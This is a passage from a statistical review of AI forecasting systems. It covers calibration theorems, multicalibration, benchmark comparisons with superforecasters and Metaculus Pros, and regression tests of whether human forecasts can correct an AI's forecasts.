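Other AI forecasts need the opposite correction. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. KalshiBench, the test, gave the models only each question and its rules. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.120, about twice what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance with the same bins. It gave 20 events a chance above 90%, averaging 95%, and only 14 of them happened. Bridgewater's curve would have raised that average to about 99%, making the error worse. A curve that improves one system's forecasts can therefore worsen those of another system, or even those of the same model with different tools.

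Nel's reliability data also allow a Murphy decomposition. For Claude Opus 4.5,

$$0.020-0.034+0.241=0.227.$$

The events happened 40% of the time, so a forecaster who answered 40% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24.

The ECE for GPT-5.2 was much higher, at 0.395, but this is probably a measurement error. The model was supposed to give a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes", but it gave a probability below 50% only once. If those numbers were probabilities of "yes", choosing the more likely answer each time would have been right on about 41% of questions, yet the model's actual answers were right on 65%. It seems to have often answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that answer. If so, its average confidence was 80%, about 15 points above its accuracy, which is still a large error. The three other models seem to have made the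 same mistake less often, so only the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are reasonably safe to use.

Errors were much smaller on Prophet Arena, a live benchmark built on Kalshi's markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models the same news and current market prices for 1,367 events that had settled by October 2025.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
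| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Market price | 0.069 | 0.187 |

Llama-4-Scout was slightly better calibrated than the market but much less accurate. The models' low ECEs may partly reflect the prices they saw. Events with many possible outcomes also make calibration easier. If 30 teams could win a championship, at least 29 of them will lose, so a forecaster can be calibrated on most of the 30 forecasts by giving every weak team a probability near zero.

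Results published in 2026 still concern fairly old models. Li and colleagues give a decomposition for a Claude Opus model on Polymarket questions that settled after its training:

$$0.012-0.034+0.215=0.193.$$

A perfect recalibration curve would have improved this score by at most 0.012, and some of that is noise. Miscalibration was higher (0.023) on older questions, whose answers the model might have learned in training, but so was resolution (0.048). The newest models in the study are from the Claude 4.6 generation, so the study doesn't show whether later systems still make errors that a simple curve could correct.

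### How to pass without knowing anything

As in the rain example, a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency can be calibrated, but only if that frequency is stable. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved a stronger result in *Asymptotic Calibration*: an ignorant forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to defeat it.

The forecaster has to randomise, because an opponent who knows a deterministic forecasting rule can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise. Forecasts below 50% are then always too low and the rest always too high, each by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra's opponent knows the forecaster's method and past forecasts, but not the result of its next random draw.

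A simpler method that Foster published later shows how this works. For each probability on a grid, the forecaster records how many of the events it gave that probability happened, minus how many it should have expected. Suppose it has said 30% ten times and five of those events happened, a surplus of two. It has also said 40% ten times and two happened, a shortfall of two. For its next forecast, it chooses between 30% and 40% by tossing a coin.

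| | If it says 30% | If it says 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Balance if the event happens | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| Balance if it does not happen | +1.7 | −2.4 |

Whatever the opponent does, one of the two forecasts improves the record and the other worsens it by a similar amount. The forecaster can always find either a forecast with a balance of zero or a neighbouring pair like this, because 0% never has a shortfall and 100% never has a surplus. Over time the balances become small relative to the number of questions, apart from an error that depends on the spacing of the grid.

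The theorem requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making its next forecast, so the method would not work on a benchmark that asks 1,000 questions on the same day. Its guarantee applies in the long run, and after 1,000 questions the guaranteed error of methods like this is still on the order of 0.1. But in any finite test, someone who knows the usual frequency for each type of question can often get a good calibration score without such a method, so a good score is weak evidence of knowledge.

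Sandroni (2003), in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to a very broad class of finite-length tests. Suppose a test uses only one forecaster's predictions and the outcomes. Suppose also that anyone who knows the true probabilities would pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about them can randomise its predictions so that it has at least a 95% chance of passing on every possible sequence of outcomes.

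The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knows the probabilities nature has chosen, it can pass by announcing them. The minimax theorem, which applies to games where one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster also has a randomized strategy that works without knowing them.

This theorem would not apply to a test that required high resolution, but such a test would fail honest forecasters whenever events were truly unpredictable. Someone who correctly gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin has no resolution. The theorem also shows only that a winning strategy exists. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs tests that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving problems thought to be computationally infeasible.

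Sandroni's result covers finite tests, which end on a known date. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extends it to tests that can continue indefinitely. The test must again be unlikely to reject someone who knows the true probabilities, and the decision to reject a forecaster at any point must depend only on the forecasts and outcomes so far, not on what the forecaster would predict later. Most practical monitoring of an AI's forecasts has this form, so a long record of passing doesn't remove the problem.

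### Comparing two forecasters

These results change when a second forecaster is present. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, studied a test for two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. For each forecaster, the test multiplies the probabilities they gave to what happened, and it chooses the forecaster with the larger product. This is the same as comparing total logarithmic scores.

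Suppose the informed forecaster gives an event its true probability $p$, and the other gives it $r$. The ratio of the uninformed forecaster's probability to the informed one's is $r/p$ if the event happens and $(1-r)/(1-p)$ if it does not. Its expected value is

$$p\cdot\frac{r}{p}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{1-r}{1-p}=1.$$

The product of these ratios over many questions therefore also has an expected value of 1, so the uninformed forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever leading by a factor of 20, however it chooses its forecasts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that, within a fixed time, the test will very probably identify the informed forecaster, unless the uninformed one's forecasts are close to the truth on all but a limited number of questions.

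The example with two signals shows why a second forecaster matters. Testing the AI alone reveals no problem, but a forecaster who knows both signals leads it by a factor of 20, on average, after about 92 questions.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a win shows only which forecaster had the better logarithmic score. The 5% limit also assumes that each forecast accounts for the outcomes of earlier questions. The limit can fail if both sides forecast many related events at once, because one election could decide most of the questions.

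Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, proposed a test closer to the definition of efficiency. Their cross-calibration test checks whether each forecaster is calibrated for every combination of forecasts from the whole group, which means $E[Y \mid p,h]=p$, where $p$ is the forecaster's own forecast and $h$ is the other forecasters' forecasts. In the example, the event happens 90% of the time when the AI says 80% and the humans say 60%, so both the AI and the humans fail the test.

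The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of questions. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass, whatever the others do. An uninformed forecaster who competes with an informed one fails, except when the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a topological sense. A finite test gives no such guarantee, and more combinations of forecasts leave fewer questions in each. With two possible forecasts on each side, 1,000 independent questions spread evenly give 250 per combination, so an error of 0.1 in an 80% forecast is about four standard errors. With ten bins on each side, there are 100 combinations with about ten questions each, and the same error is less than one standard error.

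### Calibration against a stated class of corrections

Multicalibration makes the problem more manageable by specifying the groups in advance. Let $C$ be a class of groups, such as questions about elections or questions due within a week. A forecaster is multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in $C$ and every forecast value $v$,

$$|E[Y-v \mid p=v,\ S]| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Formal versions ignore combinations of $S$ and $v$ that are too rare to check.

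Each violation of the condition gives a correction that improves the AI's score. Suppose that election events to which the AI gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time. Changing those forecasts to 80% improves their average Brier score by $0.1^2$. If they make up 5% of all questions, the overall score improves by 0.0005. In general, removing an average error of $\Delta$ from a share $\gamma$ of the questions improves the overall score by $\gamma\Delta^2$.

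Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used this fact to construct multicalibrated predictors. Their algorithm searches for a violation, corrects it and repeats. Every correction improves the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. For example, if an AI starts with a score of 0.16 and each correction removes an error of at least 0.05 from at least 5% of the questions, the algorithm can make at most 1,280 corrections. When it stops, no correction of this form can improve the score by more than a small amount. The AI is then approximately efficient, in the weaker sense introduced earlier, relative to people who can make only those corrections. Finding a violation can be hard when the class is large and complicated.

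Outcome indistinguishability, which Dwork and colleagues studied, expresses the same idea through simulation. The simulation replaces each real outcome with one drawn at random using the AI's probability. The AI passes if no auditor in a stated class can tell the real data from the simulated data. In the example with two signals, an auditor could count the cases in which the AI says 80%, signal B is favourable and the event happens. These make up 22.5% of real cases but only 20% of simulated ones, so the AI fails. If the auditors cannot see signal B, the AI passes. Dwork and colleagues proved that passing against auditors who see each case, its outcome and its forecast is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.

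Testing more corrections takes more questions per group, but the number grows slowly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that $\ln(2K/0.05)/(2\alpha^2)$ independent questions in each group are enough to measure all $K$ average errors to within $\alpha$ with 95% confidence. With $\alpha=0.1$, about 185 questions are enough for one correction, and about 530 per group are enough for 1,000. The tester must list the corrections before seeing the outcomes.

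These guarantees hold only if future questions resemble past ones. Election questions from a quiet year may be of little use for predicting the AI's errors in a turbulent one. As with the rationality tests, the result also depends on which corrections the tester thought to include.

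## Results against superforecasters and professional forecasters

As of late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best human forecasters on questions that settle within a few months. The main comparisons with superforecasters and with Metaculus's Pros show no clear overall lead for either side, although the humans were well ahead as recently as mid-2025.

Average scores can count against efficiency, but they can't establish it. As derived earlier, an efficient AI beats any forecast that people could have made at the time, and its expected lead in Brier score equals the average squared difference between the two forecasts. If the AI's forecasts typically differ from the humans' by 10 percentage points, its Brier score should be better by 0.01 on average. A clear human win therefore refutes efficiency, and so would a precise tie if the AI's and humans' forecasts often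 differed.

### Early claims of parity

In 2024, three research groups reported that language models had come close to human crowds or overtaken them. Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news before forecasting and came close to the accuracy of crowds on forecasting platforms. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions and found no significant difference from a human crowd. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, as assumed earlier, a test with 31 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a Brier difference of about 0.075. That is nearly three times the gap that ForecastBench first found between superforecasters and the best AI model, so the test could easily have missed a gap as small as the one in ForecastBench.

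Phan and colleagues went further and claimed that their system was better than human forecasters. According to a 2026 Metaculus review of such claims, the system had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 settled Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. With the same assumed standard deviation, that lead is less than a fifth of a standard error. Before recalibration, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and the researchers did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts.

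In September 2024, Halawi reported that he could not reproduce the result on a different set of questions. Critics also pointed out that the system could have had access to later information, either through wrongly dated Google results or because of confusion about the model's knowledge cutoff. Even a reliable result would have shown only parity with a Metaculus crowd, which is a weaker benchmark than a panel of superforecasters.

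Bridgewater's researchers made a stronger case in 2025. Their system scored 0.108 on settled ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. But it was ahead only because of the recalibration described earlier, which they did not apply to the superforecasters' forecasts.

Leakage could explain a lead this small. The researchers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but an AI may read many results for each question. If it read 50 and leaks were independent, it would see at least one leak on 56% of questions. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share. Still, in the experiment on date-filtered searches, pages with serious leaks improved an AI's Brier score by 0.13. The same improvement on 2–3% of questions would account for the whole lead of 0.003.

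The Bridgewater system also forecast 64 open markets in August 2025, which ruled out this kind of leakage. That test compared the system with market prices, not superforecasters, and the researchers acknowledged that 64 markets were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. The backtest is therefore weak evidence of parity. It is compatible with efficiency only if the system's forecasts typically differed from the superforecasters' by about 5 percentage points, because an efficient system with a larger typical difference should have had a larger lead.

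### ForecastBench

In ForecastBench's original comparison, which Karger and colleagues published in 2025, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 on 200 questions, and the best AI model had a score of 0.122 on the same questions. The difference was highly significant, which ruled out parity with superforecasters, and therefore epistemic efficiency, for the models of 2024.

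In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. AI had already overtaken the general public. A year earlier, the public's median forecast had ranked second, behind the superforecasters, but Metaculus notes that it had since dropped to 22nd. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028).

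The superforecasters still led in April 2026. On market questions, their Brier Index was 80.3 and the best AI system's was 75.8, which Good Judgment converts to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059. The AIs caught up with the superforecasters on database questions in May.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to review their reasoning and choose a final forecast. The institute used one-sided tests to assess whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters.

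| Developer | One-sided p-value | Approximate size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.2 standard errors |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.15 and 0.16 | 1.0 standard errors |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 standard errors |

The last column converts the p-values using a normal distribution. None of the gaps is significant, but the evidence for parity is weaker for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind than for Cassi's. A measured gap of 1.1 standard errors is compatible with a true gap of zero, but also with one nearly three times as large. The institute described the overlapping confidence intervals as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, but it did not report an equivalence test.

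The results also differed by type of question. On market questions, Cassi's system and an anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median, but neither the AIs nor the superforecasters clearly beat the market price shown with the questions. On database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. This leaderboard lists systems once at least 225 of their database questions have settled, usually about ten days after they enter.

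Those 17 entries are the best evidence in ForecastBench that AI is better than superforecasters at anything, but the rankings are provisional. The institute says its own analysis found early rankings to be stable. But Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the same board in March 2026, and three had dropped below them by April. Seventeen entries are harder to dismiss as luck than four, unless many come from the same few developers and make the same errors.

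### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, responded to the July announcement by arguing that the benchmark understates what superforecasters can do. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its objections deserve attention, and the institute accepts some of them.

The main objection is that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, while AI developers have kept improving their systems. The institute lists this as a caveat and says the statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time. The old forecasts are still a legitimate benchmark if the adjustment for difficulty works, but they measure what superforecasters could do with 2024 tools. Metaculus reports that in an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If today's superforecasters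 get even part of that benefit from better models, their 2024 forecasts are easier to match than their current ones.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. On average, about eight people answered each question, while the company's clients get at least 16 forecasters with a basic order, who can discuss the question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The company cites randomised trials in which teams outperformed individuals.

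The number of people probably matters less than the discussion. Suppose each person's forecast differs from the average of a very large panel by about 10 percentage points, and these differences are independent. Averaging eight forecasts then adds $0.01/8$, or 0.00125, to the expected Brier score. Averaging 16 adds about 0.0006, so doubling the panel improves the score by only about 0.0006. If teams have a substantial advantage, it must come mainly from sharing evidence and correcting one another.

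A reader of Bastani and colleagues' 2025 announcement made the opposite complaint, that ForecastBench compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That objection was reasonable for GPT-4.5 but applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models. The AI should be compared with whichever it would replace, whether that is one superforecaster, the median of a crowd or a team.

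The third disagreement is about the questions. Good Judgment argues that many market questions are really database questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It says its clients ask about new political situations and risks for which there is little data. But a question that a database can settle may still require judgement to forecast, because a goal-scoring record doesn't show which players will be injured or which teams will reach the later rounds.

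Good Judgment's better point is that the sources and templates for the database questions are now public, so developers can design and train systems for them, whereas the superforecasters first saw these questions in 2024. The database questions count for half of the overall score, so an AI could match superforecasters on the benchmark while remaining behind them on subjects its developers had not prepared for.

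Good Judgment also raises the concern that AI systems may be copying market prices. A system that copies a good price can match the superforecasters' accuracy without showing much forecasting ability. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw, and they matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Nobody has shown that Cassi's system does the same, but the July announcement did not address this.

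Good Judgment offers limited evidence that humans forecast better than AI. It says that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but calls this a small sample and does not give scores. It also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI only matched the market on interest-rate decisions, and says that Metaculus's Pros had beaten the bots by a large margin. That was true of the results Metaculus had published by then, but the margin had almost disappeared in results published in September 2026.

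The institute therefore found only that the best AI systems roughly matched the median of a small group of superforecasters, who worked separately in 2024, on ForecastBench's mix of questions. This is moderate evidence of parity with that group, but not of overall superiority. It can't test efficiency because the two sides made their forecasts nearly two years apart, so nobody can calculate how far Cassi's forecasts were from the superforecasters' on the same questions, or check whether the superforecasters could have corrected them.

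The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new database questions and questions about quantities. The new round could provide forecasts from AI systems and superforecasters on the same questions. Good Judgment wants it to use questions from real decision-makers and let forecasters update their forecasts continuously, and warns that reusing the 2024 design would preserve its main weakness.

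### Metaculus's Pros and bots

Metaculus's comparison avoids the problem of old human forecasts because Pros and bots answer the same questions in each tournament. The bot team's head-to-head score is its logarithmic score minus the Pro team's, multiplied by 100 and averaged over questions. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 82% as much probability to the actual outcome as the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 99% as much.

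| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four tournaments, which refutes parity and efficiency for the bot teams of those periods. The mid-2025 result was the most decisive, with a p-value of 0.00001 by Metaculus's calculation. Metaculus saw no sign that the bots were catching up, but less than a year later the bots had almost closed the gap.

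*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the summer one that December. The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Its two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The last interval in the table comes from that calculation. The bots' apparent improvement between the two tournaments could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.784$).

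Much of the progress seems to come from specialised systems. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give a model a standard prompt and a summary of the news. In every earlier tournament, one of them had finished in the top ten, and one came first in early 2025, but none made the top ten in spring 2026. The best of them used GPT-5.1. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several searches in parallel, used other tools to read the pages that would settle each question, and combined repeated forecasts.

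The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of what a general-purpose model can do by itself. In May 2026, Metaculus estimated that the best such model trailed the Pros by about 16 peer-score points, and that simple bots would catch up around June 2027 if the trend continued. Astral Codex Ten was more optimistic in November, estimating that general-purpose models were only about six months behind the specialised systems and expecting them to match top humans by the end of the year.

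The Pros can also use AI models, so their results show how well skilled people forecast with the tools they choose, and may overstate how well they would do without those tools.

Metaculus reports that the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions in the spring tournament, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A forecaster can win more often without being more accurate. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, the AI forecasts 90% and a person forecasts 95%. The person gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 90% of the time, but the AI has the better expected score because the person loses by much more when the event doesn't happen.

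The bots scored −2.5 on the 63 yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but 3.5 on the 21 questions about continuous quantities. In mid-2025 they had been far behind on all three types. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small samples, so these results don't establish that bots are better at forecasting quantities.

Individual rankings seemed more favourable to the Pros, nine of whom finished above every bot in spring, but Metaculus ranked competitors by total score, and some bots had missed questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut ranked 15th by total score, although its average of 23.2 points over 71 questions was the fifth best among the top 20 competitors. The 95% interval for that average ran from 11 to 35, so the bot could also have been lucky. In summer, only four Pros finished above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

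Together, the 2026 tournaments are good evidence that the best bots are close to the Pros on short-range questions, but they don't show that the bots are better. In spring, the interval ran from a Pro lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2.

### What a near-tie implies about efficiency

The spring result says a little more about efficiency than about parity. Let $L$ be the AI's logarithmic score minus the humans' on a yes-or-no question. If the AI's forecast $p$ is correct and the humans forecast $p+\delta$, with $\delta$ small, then

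$$E[L] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(L) \approx \frac{\delta^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

An efficient AI's expected lead is about half the variance of the score differences, so a tester can estimate it without seeing the individual forecasts. The lead should be close to zero if the two sides rarely disagree and larger if they often do, because disagreement makes the score differences vary more.

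The confidence interval for spring 2026 implies that the score differences had a standard deviation of about 18 points, or 0.18 before multiplying by 100. Half of its square is about 0.0165, so an efficient bot team should have led by about 1.65 points. The bot team trailed by 1.25 points, which is only 0.7 standard errors below a tie but 2.9 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, below the expected lead.

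This result suggests that the bots were inefficient relative to the Pros, but chance could still explain it. The calculation is also rough, because it assumes modest disagreements and independent questions and treats questions about quantities like yes-or-no questions. Given how much the bots and the Pros disagreed, a test would need about 950 independent questions, rather than the tournament's 99, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an exact tie from the lead that efficiency predicts.

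The organisers could avoid the approximation by testing directly whether the Pros' forecasts predict the bots' errors.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of competitors, while humans took third and fourth. In the previous season, humans took the top two places and the AI from the startup Preseen came third.

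The win attracted more attention than Metaculus's comparisons with its Pros. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* said AI models already matched the best superforecasters and called the Cup result historic. Before the season ended, Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, had more cautiously compared such results to exhibition matches.

The Cup is an open tournament. Metaculus (2026) describes next season's competition as being for new and experienced forecasters, with new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes. People choose whether to enter the Cup and how much time to spend on it, whereas Metaculus selects and pays the Pros in FutureEval. An AI that wins the Cup has beaten the people who entered, who may not include the best human forecasters.

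A Cup also has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, so luck strongly affects who wins. Suppose there are 50 equally skilled serious competitors, ten of them AIs. An AI would win 20% of the time. If everyone's luck were independent, AIs would take at least three of the top five places about 5% of the time. But AIs built on similar models tend to make similar errors, so they are more likely to do well or badly together. Three high places for AIs are therefore less surprising than they would be for three unrelated people.

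Large numbers of casual entrants can make an AI's rank in a tournament look more impressive than it is. One of Metaculus's simple bots would have ranked 33rd among the 1,130 human entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, in the top 3%. Only 54 of those entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot would also have ranked 33rd among them, in the lower half.

The September result is consistent with the near-ties in FutureEval and adds some evidence that the best AIs can compete with strong human forecasters. It is weak evidence that they forecast better than those humans, and it provides no evidence about whether they are epistemically efficient. To learn whether people could have corrected the winning AI, researchers would have to compare its forecast on each question with those of the humans in third and fourth place, and check whether the differences predicted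 the AI's errors.

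## Testing whether human judgement can correct the AI's forecasts

The most direct test of efficiency is whether people can improve an AI's score by changing its forecasts. A tester can look for such improvements in forecasts that people and the AI have already made, or ask people to revise the AI's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

### When a correction helps

Suppose someone adds a correction $g$ to the AI's forecast $p$. The correction can differ from question to question, and is zero wherever the person leaves the forecast alone. The new squared error is

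$$(Y-p-g)^2 = (Y-p)^2 - 2g(Y-p) + g^2,$$

so the expected Brier score changes by

$$E[g^2] - 2E[g(Y-p)].$$

The first term is the penalty for moving the forecasts, and the second is the benefit of moving them in the direction of the AI's errors. If the benefit is positive, a small enough positive multiple of $g$ improves the score, because halving $g$ cuts the penalty to a quarter but the benefit only to a half. If the benefit is negative, reversing the sign of $g$ makes it positive. So people can improve the AI's score exactly when they can construct some $g$ correlated with its error, in the sense that $E[g(Y-p)]$ is not zero.

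The best multiple of a given correction is

$$\lambda = \frac{E[g(Y-p)]}{E[g^2]},$$

which is also the slope from regressing the AI's error on the correction, without a constant. Applying that multiple lowers the Brier score by $\lambda^2E[g^2]$. The correction as it stands improves the score only if $\lambda$ is above one half.

In the example with two signals, a person who holds signal B and moves every forecast by 0.1 in the right direction has $\lambda=1$ and improves the score by 0.01. A person who moves every forecast by 0.25 in the right direction is just as good at telling which way the AI is wrong, but makes the score worse by 0.0125. That person has $\lambda=0.4$, so shrinking their corrections to 40% of their size would give the full 0.01 improvement.

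A test of direction also needs fewer questions than a test of scores. With corrections of 0.1, it takes about 120 questions to show that the corrections predict the AI's errors, compared with the earlier figure of about 470 to show that the revised forecasts score better. The direction test needs fewer because it doesn't subtract the penalty $g^2$ from the benefit.

### Two regressions

The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz published the simplest test of this kind in 1969. The tester fits a line to the outcomes,

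$$Y = \alpha + \beta p + u,$$

and checks whether $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. Subtracting $p$ from both sides shows that this is a search for corrections of the form $a+bp$, which use nothing except the AI's own forecast. It is a straight-line version of the recalibration curve. For the AI that gave 95% to events that happened 85% of the time and 5% to events that happened 15% of the time, the slope is 0.78 and the intercept 0.11. The AI with signal A has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so it passes.

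An encompassing test checks whether adding a human forecast, $h$, improves the AI's forecast, $p$. One version blends the two into $(1-w)p+wh$, which corrects $p$ by $g=w(h-p)$. If the best weight $w$ is zero, blending in the human forecast cannot help. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, trace the formula for the best weight to Bates and Granger (1969).

In the two-signal example, the best weight on the human forecast is only 0.1. This lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.159, an improvement that takes about 1,250 questions to detect. The weight is small because moving towards the human forecast adds information from signal B but reduces the weight on signal A. When both signals are favourable, the AI's 80% is too low, but the humans' 60% is even lower, so blending them lowers a forecast that should be raised.

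Another version, which Ray Fair and Robert Shiller developed in the late 1980s, gives each forecast its own coefficient:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta p + \gamma h + u.$$

Here the coefficients are $\beta=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=-0.5$, so adding $h-0.5$ (the human forecast minus 50%) to the AI's forecast gives the true chance in all four cases. Regressing the AI's error on $h-0.5$ therefore gives a slope of 1.

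| Test | Correction it looks for | Result with two signals | Best Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mincer–Zarnowitz | $a+bp$ | No error found | 0.160 | – |
| Blend | $w(h-p)$ | Weight of 0.1 on humans | 0.159 | 1,250 |
| Separate coefficients | $b(h-0.5)$ | Slope of 1 | 0.150 | 120 |

If the human forecast gets a small weight in a blend with the AI's, that is poor evidence that people have little information the AI lacks. The weight depends on how much the human forecast leaves out as well as on what it adds.

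A high correlation between the two sides' errors is poor evidence too. Signals A and B are independent, but the errors of the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.77, because an unlikely outcome gives both forecasts a large error. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-5's errors and people's errors on ForecastBench. That figure is also hard to interpret because the human forecasts in the paper's data have an average squared error of 0.514. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and the public's median forecast on ForecastBench scored about 0.15, so it may be that forecasts were matched to outcomes incorrectly.

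Estimating separate coefficients takes more questions when the AI's forecasts and the humans' are correlated, as they usually are in real data. If their correlation is $r$, the test needs $1/(1-r^2)$ times as many questions as it would with uncorrelated forecasts. That is about five times as many at 0.9, and more than 80 times as many at 0.994, the correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices it was given.

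Each coefficient that the tester estimates from $n$ independent past questions also worsens the expected score on new questions by about $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the remaining squared error. With fewer than about 160 past questions, the estimated blend in the example would on average do worse than the AI alone, even though the true best weight is above zero. Estimating the slope on $h-0.5$ improves the expected score after about 15 past questions. Ren and Wang note that simple averages of economists' forecasts often beat combinations with estimated weights, and small samples are one reason. Here, however, a simple average made the AI's score worse, so it is not a safe substitute.

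### Bridgewater's test against market prices

In Bridgewater's study of its own system, Alur and colleagues ran an encompassing test that used a prediction market's price as the human forecast. They blended the price with the AI's forecast, using nonnegative weights that added up to one. They scored the blend on each question with weights fitted to the other questions.

| | ForecastBench market questions | Liquid markets |
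|---|---|---|
| Questions | 76 | 1,610 |
| AI's Brier score | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Market price's Brier score | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the AI (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Weight on the price (95% interval) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.58) | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| Blend's Brier score | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On ForecastBench the blend did slightly worse than the AI alone, so adding the price didn't help. Two facts weaken this as evidence that the AI is efficient. With only 76 questions, the best weight on the price could be anything from zero to more than a half. The AI's score of 0.075 also matches that of a version that had access to the price, whereas the system scored 0.085 without it. So the price probably contained information that the AI's research had missed, and the AI had already used it before the test began.

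The result was different for MarketLiquid, a benchmark of liquid markets on politics, economics and technology. These markets had been open for at least a week, with at least 5,000 contracts traded, and settled in April and May 2025. Adding the market price to the AI's forecast improved its score by 0.020, twice the improvement from signal B in the example. The AI was therefore inefficient relative to anyone who could look up the price. But the combined forecast also scored about 0.005 better than the price alone, which suggests that traders were inefficient relative to the AI.

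Both conclusions follow from how much the AI's forecasts differed from the market price. If $D$ is the average squared difference between them and $w$ is the best weight on the price, the blend improves on the AI's score by $w^2D$ and on the price's by $(1-w)^2D$. The reported figures imply that $D$ was about 0.044, a typical difference of 21 percentage points. If either the AI or the traders had been efficient relative to the other, they would have led by about 0.044. The traders led by only 0.015, so neither was efficient relative to the other.

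The finding that the AI is inefficient is more secure than the finding that it improves on the market price. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each forecast at five dates, so each group of five questions shares an outcome. In the extreme case where five such questions carry no more information than one, the correct intervals would be 2.2 times as wide as intervals that treat the questions as independent. If the reported intervals assume independence, the weight on the price would still be well above zero after this widening, but the weight on the AI might not be. (The weights add up to one, so the two intervals should mirror each other, but they don't quite, and one of the limits may be a misprint.) This was also a backtest, and any leaked information would have raised the AI's weight. Leakage could therefore explain the AI's apparent improvement on the price, but not the finding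 that the AI is inefficient.

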